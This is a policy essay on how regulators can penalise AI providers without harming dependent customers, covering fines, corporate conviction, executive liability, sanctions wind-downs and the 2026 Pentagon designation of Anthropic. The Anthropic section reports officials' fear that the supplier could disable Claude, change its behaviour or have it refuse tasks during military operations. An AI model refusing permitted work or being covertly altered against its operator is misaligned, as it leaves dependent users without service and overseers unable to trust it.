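Ordinary price theory suggests that customers mostly won't end up paying for a single fine on past conduct, although companies often warn that they will. For example, a provider with 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve makes $120 million a month. If it raised the price to $21 and lost a tenth of its subscribers, it would make 9 million × $13 = $117 million. A $300 million fine would reduce its profit by the same amount at either price, so it would still do better to charge $20. A provider that could make more by charging $21 would have done so before the fine.

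A penalty that grows with the number of customers can push prices up. If the regulator charged $4 a month for each subscriber until the provider complied, a subscription price of $20 would leave the provider $80 million and a price of $21 would leave it $81 million, so it would raise the price. The regulator should therefore base the fine on past revenue, or set a daily penalty that does not depend on how many people use the service.

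The argument assumes that the provider already charges whatever earns it most, and many AI providers don't. They use investors' money to give away a great deal of service and win users. A large fine could push one to shrink its free version or raise prices sooner than planned, and letting it pay in instalments would reduce that risk. Compliance may also add a cost to every request, for example when a new filter has to check each picture, and customers will probably bear part of that cost. A provider may decide that a small market is no longer worth the risk and leave. No AI provider seems to have paid a fine large enough to show which effect dominates.

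Shareholders bear whatever part of a fine the company doesn't pass on to customers. Most of them knew nothing of the breach, though they would have shared the profit from it. They can also lose no more than their shares are worth, so a start-up with $20 million in the bank has no more reason to fear a $200 million fine than a $20 million one. Coffee (2022), a law professor at Columbia, describes a choice between holding shareholders responsible for a company's wrongs and holding its executives responsible, and thinks both options have drawbacks.

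### Arthur Andersen and the fear of killing a company

A penalty that destroys the provider would hurt its customers as surely as blocking its service would. American prosecutors have worried about this since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States and 85,000 worldwide, according to the Rochester Business Journal's *Collateral damage* (2005).

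Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid its losses and went bankrupt in December 2001. In October, as Enron was failing, Andersen's staff destroyed paper and electronic records of their Enron work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, demanded documents from Andersen on 8 November. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice, and in June a jury convicted it.

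Andersen's clients began leaving when the firm was indicted, before any verdict. The conviction then ended its right to audit public companies, which the law review article *Indicting corporations revisited* treats as a death sentence for an accounting firm. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then about 200 people were left at the firm, closing it down, Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*.

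Prosecutors had charged only one person over the shredding, David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account. At trial they did not argue that the firm's management as a whole was corrupt, nor did the law require them to. So tens of thousands of people lost their jobs over the acts of a few. Andersen's clients also had to find new auditors, with only four comparable firms to choose from. But Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told Greenhouse that the outcome had probably been better for investors, because it took something on that scale to overcome the accounting firms' resistance to reform.

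After Andersen, the Justice Department settled many of its cases against large companies with deferred prosecution agreements. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* explains that the company pays a fine, promises reforms and usually admits what it did. A monitor sometimes supervises the company. If it keeps its promises for two or three years, the department drops the charges. The company therefore keeps any licence it would lose if convicted. The Commerce Department similarly held a penalty in reserve against ZTE.

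Markoff (2012) doubted the fear behind these agreements, that a criminal conviction can destroy a company. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, he looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, he counted 51 convicted companies, of which 36 were still on the same stock exchange under the same name, 11 had merged or sold themselves on good terms, and four had failed for reasons other than the conviction. He concluded that prosecutors should seek convictions more often, because a guilty plea can impose the same compliance programme as a deferred agreement.

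His count weakens the general claim that conviction kills companies, but it probably leaves out the most fragile ones, because prosecutors were already using deferred agreements for companies they feared might not survive. Even with no failures in 51 cases, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, by the same calculation that gave the size of the test for image filters. That risk is much more serious for a provider that hospitals and thousands of software companies rely on than for an ordinary manufacturer.

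Markoff more usefully asks whether a conviction threatens the company's core business. Andersen's conviction took away the permission it needed to audit, whereas a convicted oil company can still sell oil. Most AI providers look more like the oil company, since they don't need a licence to operate in the United States or the EU. That would change if a licensing law disqualified convicted companies, or if public hospitals could not buy from them. Before charging a provider, a prosecutor should list the permissions and contracts that would end automatically, and ask the responsible bodies whether they would grant waivers.

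Public Citizen objects that deferred agreements let companies offend repeatedly, and a provider that expects one deal after another will treat them as a routine business expense. Some critics also believe that avoiding a conviction limits the damage to a company's reputation. *Does Conviction Matter?* by Alexander and Arlen examines this claim. Customers may learn as much from an agreement with a detailed public account of what the company did as from a guilty plea. The repeat-offender objection is harder to answer, and it supports a rule that a second breach brings a conviction.

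### Four ways to reach executives

When a company is fined, the person who decided to break the law can still profit. According to Fortune (2002), the drug company ICN pleaded guilty to misleading investors about whether regulators had approved its main drug, and paid $5.6 million. Prosecutors said its chairman, Milan Panic, had made more than $1 million by selling shares during the fraud, but they never charged him. The SEC did try to bar him from running any listed company.

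The deterrence condition also applies to managers. At the same 25% chance of a penalty, a personal loss of $4 million is enough to deter a manager who will get a $1 million bonus for the early release. That is a fiftieth of the fine on the company. Prison or the end of a career may deter a manager more than a $4 million loss.

| Form | How it works | What the authority has to prove |
|---|---|---|
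| Sworn certification | An officer signs that a report is true | The report was false and the officer knew it |
| Named responsible manager | One manager answers for a defined area | A breach occurred in that area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Disqualification | A court or regulator bars someone from running companies | Usually a breach, and that the person is unfit for the job |
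| Criminal offence | A prosecutor brings a charge that can lead to prison | Every element beyond reasonable doubt, often including consent, connivance or neglect |

Certification is well suited to regulating AI providers. Proving that a manager released an unsafe model means arguing about what "unsafe" meant at the time. If she signed a statement that a particular test ran on a particular date with a particular result, a prosecutor only has to show that the statement was false and that she knew it. Having to sign also gives her a reason to demand evidence from her staff first.

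Naming a responsible manager in advance prevents everyone in a large company from claiming that somebody else decided. But a provider could name a compliance officer who has no power to stop a release and let him take the blame. The law should therefore require providers to name someone who can stop a release, and should let the regulator reject an unsuitable choice.

It matters a great deal whether the named manager or the regulator has the burden of proof. In its regime for bankers, the British government first proposed to presume managers responsible for breaches in their area unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. According to Mondaq's *Individual Accountability*, it dropped this presumption before the regime took effect and left the regulator to prove that the steps were inadequate. That makes cases slower and harder for the regulator to win, but it is fairer to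 a manager whose staff deceived him.

Indemnities can defeat the purpose of fining a manager, because the company ends up paying. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay such fines. American company law often lets a firm cover directors who acted in good faith, and insurers sell policies for the same purpose. A statute should forbid the provider to pay the fine, insure against it or make it up through a later bonus, although the last of these is hard to police. Prison sentences and disqualification avoid this problem because the company cannot take them on in the manager's place.

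### British offences for technology managers

The UK has gone further than most countries in applying these ideas to technology companies. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can demand information from a provider and require it to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the provider ignores the demand, lies, or destroys the information, the named manager also commits an offence unless he took all reasonable steps to prevent it. He has a defence if he did not know the company had named him. If the provider ignored the demand, he also has a defence if he had held the job too briefly to act.

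The offence is narrow, but it supports everything else a regulator does by making violations more likely to be detected. It does not harm customers, because a provider can always answer a request for documents without shutting down any service.

Managers can also be liable when their company defies Ofcom's final decision on certain duties to protect children. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* (2023) explains that the prosecutor must show consent, connivance or neglect, and that the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Managers get ample warning, because Ofcom has to investigate, issue a provisional notice and hear the company's reply before it makes the decision. These steps also delay the threat of prison, so it would not have helped the women whose photos Grok altered in the first weeks of January.

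The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, extended executives' personal liability to intimate images shared without consent. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a report. Executives face prison, a fine or both if their platform fails without a reasonable excuse to carry out Ofcom's decision on these images, according to the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*. The Act also makes senior managers of platforms personally liable over illegal content about knives and other weapons, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

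The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent, and both offences apply to individuals as well as companies. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Act also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI chatbots, since those duties do not yet cover most of them. Until ministers do so, Ofcom's power to make a provider name a manager will not apply to many AI services. Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reports that MPs rejected a broader proposal to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots.

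Rejecting that proposal was probably right for dependent users. A tool built to make fake nude images of people has few lawful customers, so a developer who abandons it for fear of prison harms almost nobody. But a general chatbot can cause harm its developer never foresaw, and a developer facing prison for any such harm would have a strong reason to withdraw it from the country.

The Act also makes it easier to move from prosecuting a manager to prosecuting the company. Under section 250, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, according to Kingsley Napley (2026). A case against one manager may look harmless to customers but could therefore end in the provider's conviction. Prosecutors would then have to consider the same automatic consequences as if they had charged the company from the start.

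Most of the executives concerned work abroad. For that reason, Henrietta Ronson, a lawyer at Corker Binning, said in the New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) that the measure on intimate images might be "more symbolic than substantive". To extradite a manager from California, the British government would generally have to show that his conduct was also a crime in the United States, and failing to obey Ofcom is not. He could keep his job and stay out of Britain. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring a provider with staff in the country to name someone there, but only if that person has real authority over the service. Otherwise the named person takes the blame for other people's decisions.

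### How this differs from freezing someone's assets

The nearest equivalent to executive liability in sanctions is the asset freeze or travel ban on a named person. A government can freeze a businessman's accounts because of his ties to a regime, without proving that he broke any law. To punish an executive, it has to prove a particular failing. This takes longer, but it lets executives know beforehand how to avoid punishment.

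A manager at an AI provider also usually has more power to do what the authority wants than a person under targeted sanctions. The head of model releases can quickly order a safety test, while a businessman under a travel ban may have no influence over his president's army. Targeted sanctions meant to coerce worked only about a tenth of the time.

A freeze can also affect people who only trade with the target. American rules extend a freeze to companies that the target at least half owns. When the United States listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska in 2018, the sanctions affected aluminium buyers around the world. If a government froze the assets of a founder who owned most of an AI provider, cloud hosts might have to stop dealing with the provider, and its customers would lose their service as if the government had blocked it. A personal penalty should therefore state that it does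 not cover the company's property or its dealings with others.

A travel ban carries little of this risk. A charge against an executive who stays abroad works much the same way, because it keeps him out of the country and perhaps out of other countries that would arrest him. It does not harm customers, but it is a modest penalty for someone who can run the business by video.

### What happened in British banks

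The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the best test of naming managers in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, banks have had to give each top manager a written statement of responsibilities and get a regulator's approval before the manager starts the job. Managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they are responsible for. Insurers came fully under the regime in 2018.

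The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed them for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In that survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The authority urged caution about these figures because firms were answering their own regulator. A separate yearly survey of bank staff is more convincing. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is modest, and the survey data cannot separate the effect of the regime from that of the financial crisis passing.

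Formal penalties were rare. Between January 2016 and the evaluation, the authority opened investigations into 26 individuals, mostly over conduct from before the regime. Across roughly 7,850 senior posts, firms reported 16 cases in about four and a half years of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the authority's rules. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the authority could not show that the regime had increased these cuts. Jones, a Reuters reporter, wrote that lawyers were surprised at how few sanctions there had been. The best-known case was that of Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who kept his job after the regulators fined him in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

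Enforcement may be rare because managers fear the regime and behave better, or because regulators don't use it. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, leaned towards the second explanation and blamed "irresolute application". Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, later interviewed senior people in the industry and found them split on the question. By the deterrence condition, a penalty that regulators almost never impose should stop working once managers notice, and the evaluation did report that the early nervousness had faded. But much of the benefit may come from writing down who is responsible for what, which doesn't depend on punishing anyone.

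Several interviewees supported a common objection, describing managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* had reported similar behaviour in the regime's first months, when staff passed concerns upwards to protect themselves. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* summarises a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which found that banks had become more cautious. But the interviewees did not support the prediction that candidates would demand "danger money" for taking the posts, and most saw little effect on recruitment.

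The approval process caused delays, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries, but it may have kept out some poor candidates. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and the authority formally rejected none. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) keeps individual accountability but aims to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government plans to let firms fill some posts by notifying the regulator, and to shorten the legal deadline for the other decisions from three months to two. The FCA, the other British financial regulator, already decides 94.7% of its cases within two months.

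An AI law could skip the approval stage for senior appointments from the start. Providers grow and reorganise quickly, and leaving the post responsible for safety tests empty for two months could do more harm than a poor appointment. Providers could instead notify the regulator within a few days, so that it would know whom to call. Banking is only a partial precedent, because British regulators had supervised banks for decades and could judge what a reasonable manager would do. There is much less agreement about what steps are reasonable when testing a new model, so the regulator would have to write some of them down first.

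### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after Andersen's conviction. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Officers who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully. The Act also strengthened the role of independent directors and, in section 404, required companies to report on their internal financial controls.

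*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. The direct costs were large and fell most heavily on small companies, though they came down over time. According to the D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), most of the critics' worst predictions had not come true, but a net benefit was hard to prove. In a discussion published by NYU Stern, a panel of specialists thought that certification had improved behaviour more than many people expected. Because the Act changed so much at once, none of this evidence isolates the effect of certification.

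Researchers disagree more about whether the Act made managers too cautious. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared listed companies in the United States with companies elsewhere before and after 2002, and found that several measures of risk-taking fell significantly at the American ones. *How did the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affect managerial incentives?* (Hillier, McColgan and Tsekeris, 2021) studied takeovers, and found that managers with more of their pay in shares and options tended to make riskier purchases before the Act, but that this link weakened afterwards.

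One weakness of the comparison with foreign companies is that American boards had just watched Enron and Andersen collapse, and many would have become more careful without any new law. Dey (2010), in *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, called the analysis careful but raised doubts about how to interpret it. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* argues that earlier studies could not separate the Act's effects from those of other events of the time. It compared small companies that had to comply with section 404 to others that did not, and found no fall in investment or other risk-taking.

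That result is stronger evidence about section 404 than the earlier studies are. But section 404 concerns internal controls, so the result doesn't show the effect of threatening an officer with prison, which remains an open question.

A provider's safety regulator may welcome some extra caution, since it wants managers to hesitate before releasing a model they haven't tested. That caution becomes a problem when it harms customers. An executive who can go to prison over one forbidden picture, but faces no penalty for switching off image editing for a whole country, will be tempted to switch it off. Anthropic responded similarly when it was threatened with criminal charges over foreign users and cut off everyone.

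A drafter can reduce this temptation by tying personal liability to steps the manager controls, such as running the required test, answering the regulator truthfully and installing a filter by the date in an order. A manager who takes these steps should have a complete defence if a forbidden picture still gets through. The company would still be fined for the picture, and it can pay the fine while the service keeps running.

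## Exemptions, notice and wind-down periods

When fines and personal penalties fail, or the danger is too urgent to try them first, a regulator may have to ban people from dealing with the provider. A dental practice that relies on the provider's AI assistant would then lose it unless the order makes an exception. Sanctions officials make such exceptions by permitting some of what a sanction forbids, for certain people, goods or periods.

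### General and specific licences

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American financial sanctions. Once it puts a company on its blocked list, Americans must freeze any of the company's property they hold and stop doing business with it. OFAC can permit exceptions in two ways. A specific licence is a letter that lets one applicant carry out a particular transaction. A general licence is a published notice that permits a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, OFAC blocked several of the largest Russian banks but issued a general licence for energy payments through them, which it kept renewing for about three years.

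Specific licences let an official review each case beforehand, which suits rare and dangerous dealings, but they can take months and favour firms with lawyers. The dental practice would never apply for one because it doesn't know whose model reads its messages. A general licence would cover the practice without its knowledge. But nobody checks in advance who is using a general licence, so officials usually require records and reserve the right to withdraw it.

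A wind-down period is usually a general licence with an end date. It lets people perform existing contracts, collect what they are owed and find another supplier, but not sign new contracts.

The closest precedent for AI is the American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company from supplying its products in the United States, because it feared that the Russian government could use them to spy on or disrupt American computers. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July but could send updates to existing customers until 29 September. Antivirus software soon stops recognising new attacks without updates, so the extra ten weeks protected people while they looked for a replacement. The department also promised not to penalise anyone who kept using the software.

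It left a gap, however. In September many customers found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed UltraAV, a product from another company that few of them knew. Kaspersky had emailed customers about UltraAV, but many did not realise the switch would happen without their agreement. An AI provider that did the same could give years of users' private conversations to a company they do not know.

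### The humanitarian exemption

Aid agencies need permission that doesn't expire. An asset freeze forbids anyone to make money or goods available to a listed person, so an aid group may break it by paying a port fee or tax to an office that a listed armed group controls. Until 2022, only a few of the UN's sanctions regimes had a general exemption for aid, starting with Somalia's in 2010.

On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by fourteen votes to none, with India abstaining. The resolution permits the payments, goods and services needed to deliver humanitarian aid on time or to support other basic human needs, even if a UN asset freeze would otherwise forbid them. It covers UN bodies, aid groups that take part in UN-coordinated plans, and their contractors. It also applies to future freezes unless the Council decides otherwise, so the Council doesn't have to add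 an exemption to each new one. Some governments worried that armed groups would pose as charities, and the Council at first limited the exemption to two years for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda. It removed that time limit in December 2024.

The resolution clearly changed the law. The US Treasury added similar general licences to most of its own sanctions programmes within two weeks, and the European Union followed in stages. In 2024 aid groups lobbied hard to keep the exemption, which is fair evidence that it helps them. But it covers only asset freezes, so a group that wants to send metal goods to North Korea still has to ask a UN committee. It also doesn't oblige banks to process payments. There seems to be no public count of refused payments before and after the resolution, so the evidence of its effect is mostly testimony from the groups that use the exemption.

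A permission on paper may do little to reassure people, as the Syrian earthquake of February 2023 showed. American rules already allowed aid groups to work in Syria, but three days after the earthquake OFAC issued a new general licence, valid for 180 days, for all transactions related to earthquake relief. It went somewhat further than the old rules, but much of its value must have been in reassuring nervous banks again that they could handle relief payments.

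### Rusal

The best-known wind-down licences concerned aluminium. On 6 April 2018 OFAC blocked seven Russian businessmen and a dozen companies they owned or controlled, in response to what the Treasury called Russia's malign activity around the world. One of the businessmen, Oleg Deripaska, held about 70% of En+, which held about 48% of Rusal. OFAC blocked Rusal because he controlled it. Rusal was the largest aluminium producer outside China and made about 6% of the world's supply.

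OFAC gave Americans until 5 June to wind down their contracts with Rusal. Any payment to the company had to go into a frozen account, so Rusal had little reason to keep delivering. Buyers outside the United States had no clear protection, because American law allowed the Treasury to punish foreigners for significant dealings with a blocked company.

Rusal's shares lost half their value on the next trading day in Hong Kong. The London Metal Exchange stopped accepting newly made Rusal metal, and the price of aluminium rose by about a third in under two weeks, to its highest since 2011. The mining company Rio Tinto said it could not fulfil some of its contracts. Rusal owned the Aughinish refinery in Ireland, which supplied smelters elsewhere in Europe with alumina, the powder they make aluminium from. European governments warned Washington that smelters and car factories could run short.

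On 23 April, 17 days after the listing, the Treasury moved the deadline to 23 October. It dropped the frozen-account rule for Rusal and assured foreign firms that they could do whatever the licence allowed Americans to do. The Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the government was not targeting the people who depended on Rusal. The department also said the sanctions would end if Deripaska gave up control. The price of aluminium fell by about 7% that day. OFAC later extended the deadline to 12 November, then to 12 December, 7 January, 21 January and 28 January.

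The companies and the Treasury reached a deal in December. Deripaska would cut his stake in En+ to just under 45%, vote no more than 35% of the shares, and receive no cash for those he gave up. En+ would have a majority of independent directors, and the companies would report regularly to OFAC. The House of Representatives voted against the deal by 362 to 53, but opponents in the Senate got only 57 votes, three short of the number they needed. OFAC took the companies off its list on 27 January 2019 but kept Deripaska on it.

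The Treasury could fairly call this flexible design, because the licences kept aluminium moving while the threat of sanctions remained, and Deripaska gave up his majority stake. Critics in Congress called it a retreat. They argued that the Treasury had found Rusal too big to block and had accepted a deal that left many of the other shares with people and organisations close to Deripaska.

Both sides are partly right. The speed of the change on 23 April suggests that the Treasury had not planned for Rusal's customers, so it did retreat on its method. But it held to its demand for a change of control for nine months. That demand was narrow, and an outsider could check whether it had been met, much like the Garante's list for OpenAI. Russia's foreign policy, which had prompted the sanctions, did not change.

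If the Treasury had announced on 6 April the six-month period, the protection for foreign buyers and the condition for delisting, it might have got the same deal without the jump in prices. But the crash may have helped persuade Deripaska that the United States could ruin the company. The later extensions also harmed aluminium buyers, who usually agree their supplies for the next year in the autumn and couldn't plan around a supplier that might be off limits again in four weeks. Buyers who had already paid to switch suppliers turned out to have done so unnecessarily.

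### Why lawful exemptions go unused

A general licence only helps if the companies in the middle use it. A bank has a reason to process a lawful payment when

f > c + q × L

where f is its fee, c is the cost of checking the payment, q is the chance that the payment later gets the bank into trouble, and L is what that trouble would cost.

Suppose a bank would earn $100 on a charity's transfer to Syria and spend $60 checking it. If one such transfer in 100,000 leads to a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100 per transfer, so the bank would lose $60 on average. It will refuse the transfer even though it is legal. If officials promised not to punish a bank that had made certain checks, and this cut the chance of a penalty to one in a million, the expected penalty would fall to $10 and the bank would make $30 on average.

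Large penalties help to explain banks' caution about sanctions. In 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It had broken the rules deliberately, so its case was little guide to the risk for a careful bank, but few compliance officers would want to take the chance. In 2015 the World Bank found that three quarters of the large international banks it surveyed had cut back on the accounts they hold for banks in other countries. Their reasons included money-laundering rules and thin profits as well as sanctions. A 2023 US Treasury review concluded that profitability mattered most when banks dropped whole classes of customers.

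In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American non-profit, two thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. More than a third had suffered delayed transfers, and 42% had at some point carried cash instead. The network campaigns on this issue, but the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, found the same problem on a smaller scale in 2018. Seven of the 18 American-funded aid projects it examined had trouble moving money, though only one organisation reported that this had harmed its project. The consequences can be worse when the goods are medical. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranians with illnesses such as leukaemia and epilepsy struggled to get medicines that American sanctions exempted, because banks would not handle the payments.

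A cloud host that sells dozens of models earns little from any single small customer, so an exemption for dental practices will not keep their AI assistants running if the host fears a penalty for misreading the exemption.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, government pressure on an AI company affected its customers, although the company had not broken a law. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth,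 gave the company three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, rested on two laws and were much narrower, so contractors could still use Claude in work for their other customers.

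The Pentagon's case rested on the control Anthropic kept over its model. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said on a podcast, as Fortune (2026) reported, that after the American raid on Venezuela in January he had imagined the software refusing a task in the next fight and realised that the Pentagon had no alternative supplier. In August, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military that relies on an AI system faces real uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

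A six-month wind-down makes more sense for a buyer with a reasonable worry about depending on one supplier than for one that fears sabotage. Four technology trade groups made this point in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), objecting that the Pentagon called Anthropic an urgent danger but still ordered it to keep supplying the military.

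Many customers reacted to the announcement without waiting for the details. Fortune reported on 6 March that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it, and that some military contractors were already cutting ties. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency covered by the president's announcement but not by the Pentagon's designations. The trade groups' members could not tell whether a cloud platform hosting Claude among dozens of other models had to drop it even for customers with no link to the government.

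A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave contractors 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Claude in defence work, both in what they delivered and in how they built it. Contractors often could not tell which lines of code Claude had helped to write, and some expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. That estimate comes from trade groups arguing for Anthropic, so it may be high, but other reporting shows that the work was substantial. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool.

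The memo allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A Pentagon unit had to show that the work was critical, that no alternative existed and that it had a plan to limit the risk. Only the chief information officer could approve an exemption, according to CBS News. This amounted to a specific licence for the Pentagon itself, and gave contractors almost no way to obtain exemptions of their own.

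The wind-down period was also much shorter in practice than the official 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its one-page order until 21 May. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. A contractor who first learned of the rule from that notice had 54 days, because officials took 98 days to send it and the laboratory set its deadline 28 days early to leave a margin.

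### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on 26 March. Her injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully.

The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, and found for the government. The trade groups had already sent the court a brief about contractors'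 costs, but the judges' comparison did not include them. A regulator who wants courts to consider dependent businesses should have a statute that requires it, as Britain's Online Safety Act does for users.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had not explained which less intrusive measures it had considered. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

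On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they first appear to, because a company that cannot alter an installed model could still train the next version differently. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon's own testing of new versions was relevant to that risk, and that the Pentagon's record did not explain why testing would be insufficient.

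Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work. A victory for Anthropic would come too late for many of those affected, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic.

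### Surprise and notice

Of the two laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, one gives the company no notice and no chance to respond, as Lawfare points out. The other normally requires 30 days' notice, which the Pentagon skipped by declaring the matter urgent. It is hard to see what the Pentagon gained by acting without notice, since Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

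Acting without notice is useful when people could use a warning to defeat the measure. Officials freeze a bank account without notice because the owner could empty it in minutes. An AI provider could use a warning to destroy evidence or rush out a release, and users could download an open-weight model before it was withdrawn. If X had announced in January that Grok would stop undressing people in photos in a month, some users would have spent that month making as many of the pictures as they could.

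Customers need time to switch providers, and a hospital may want months to test a replacement. Letting the provider's breach continue for that long can also do harm, which the regulator has to weigh against the losses customers would suffer from an earlier cutoff.

The regulator can reduce the conflict by giving each part of the order its own date. Kaspersky had to stop selling in a month but could protect existing customers for more than three months. In the same way, an AI provider might have to stop the forbidden conduct and new sales immediately while existing customers keep the rest of the service. This works only if the provider can separate the forbidden conduct from the rest of the service. If it cannot, and the breach is quickly injuring people outside the service, the regulator should act without notice and publish its exemptions the same day. The Treasury took 17 days to publish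 exemptions for Rusal, and the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 gave Anthropic's customers no wind-down period.

Notice does not remove all the pressure on a provider. Rusal's shares halved in a day although Americans had two months to wind down their contracts, and Anthropic's customers began calling long before any deadline. But notice does let the provider keep earning for longer, and gives it time to organise its customers to lobby for an extension.

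A regulator could also privately warn a few hospitals and cloud hosts a day or two before it acts. The news might leak, and anyone who had it could use it to trade any listed shares in the provider or its customers. The warning should therefore go only to organisations whose failure could injure someone.

### Model clauses

Suppose a provider has hidden the results of a required safety test, and the regulator decides to withdraw the model. The hidden results are worrying, but nobody is being hurt from day to day. The exemptions might then read:

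1. From 1 June the provider must not supply the model to new customers. It must stop supplying consumers on 15 June, businesses on 1 September and critical operators on 1 December.
2. Businesses and critical operators are those that the records of the provider or a cloud host showed as such on 31 May. The later dates also cover the people they serve through their own products.
3. Until 1 December the provider must keep repairing security flaws and running its safety filters. It may make no other change to the model without the regulator's consent.
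4. Every customer may download its data in a common format until 90 days after its access ends. The provider may not pass a customer or its data to another company without the customer's agreement.
5. Nobody breaches this order by dealing with the provider as it allows, or by relying in good faith on a written confirmation that an account falls under clause 2. The order does not restrict the provider's other models.
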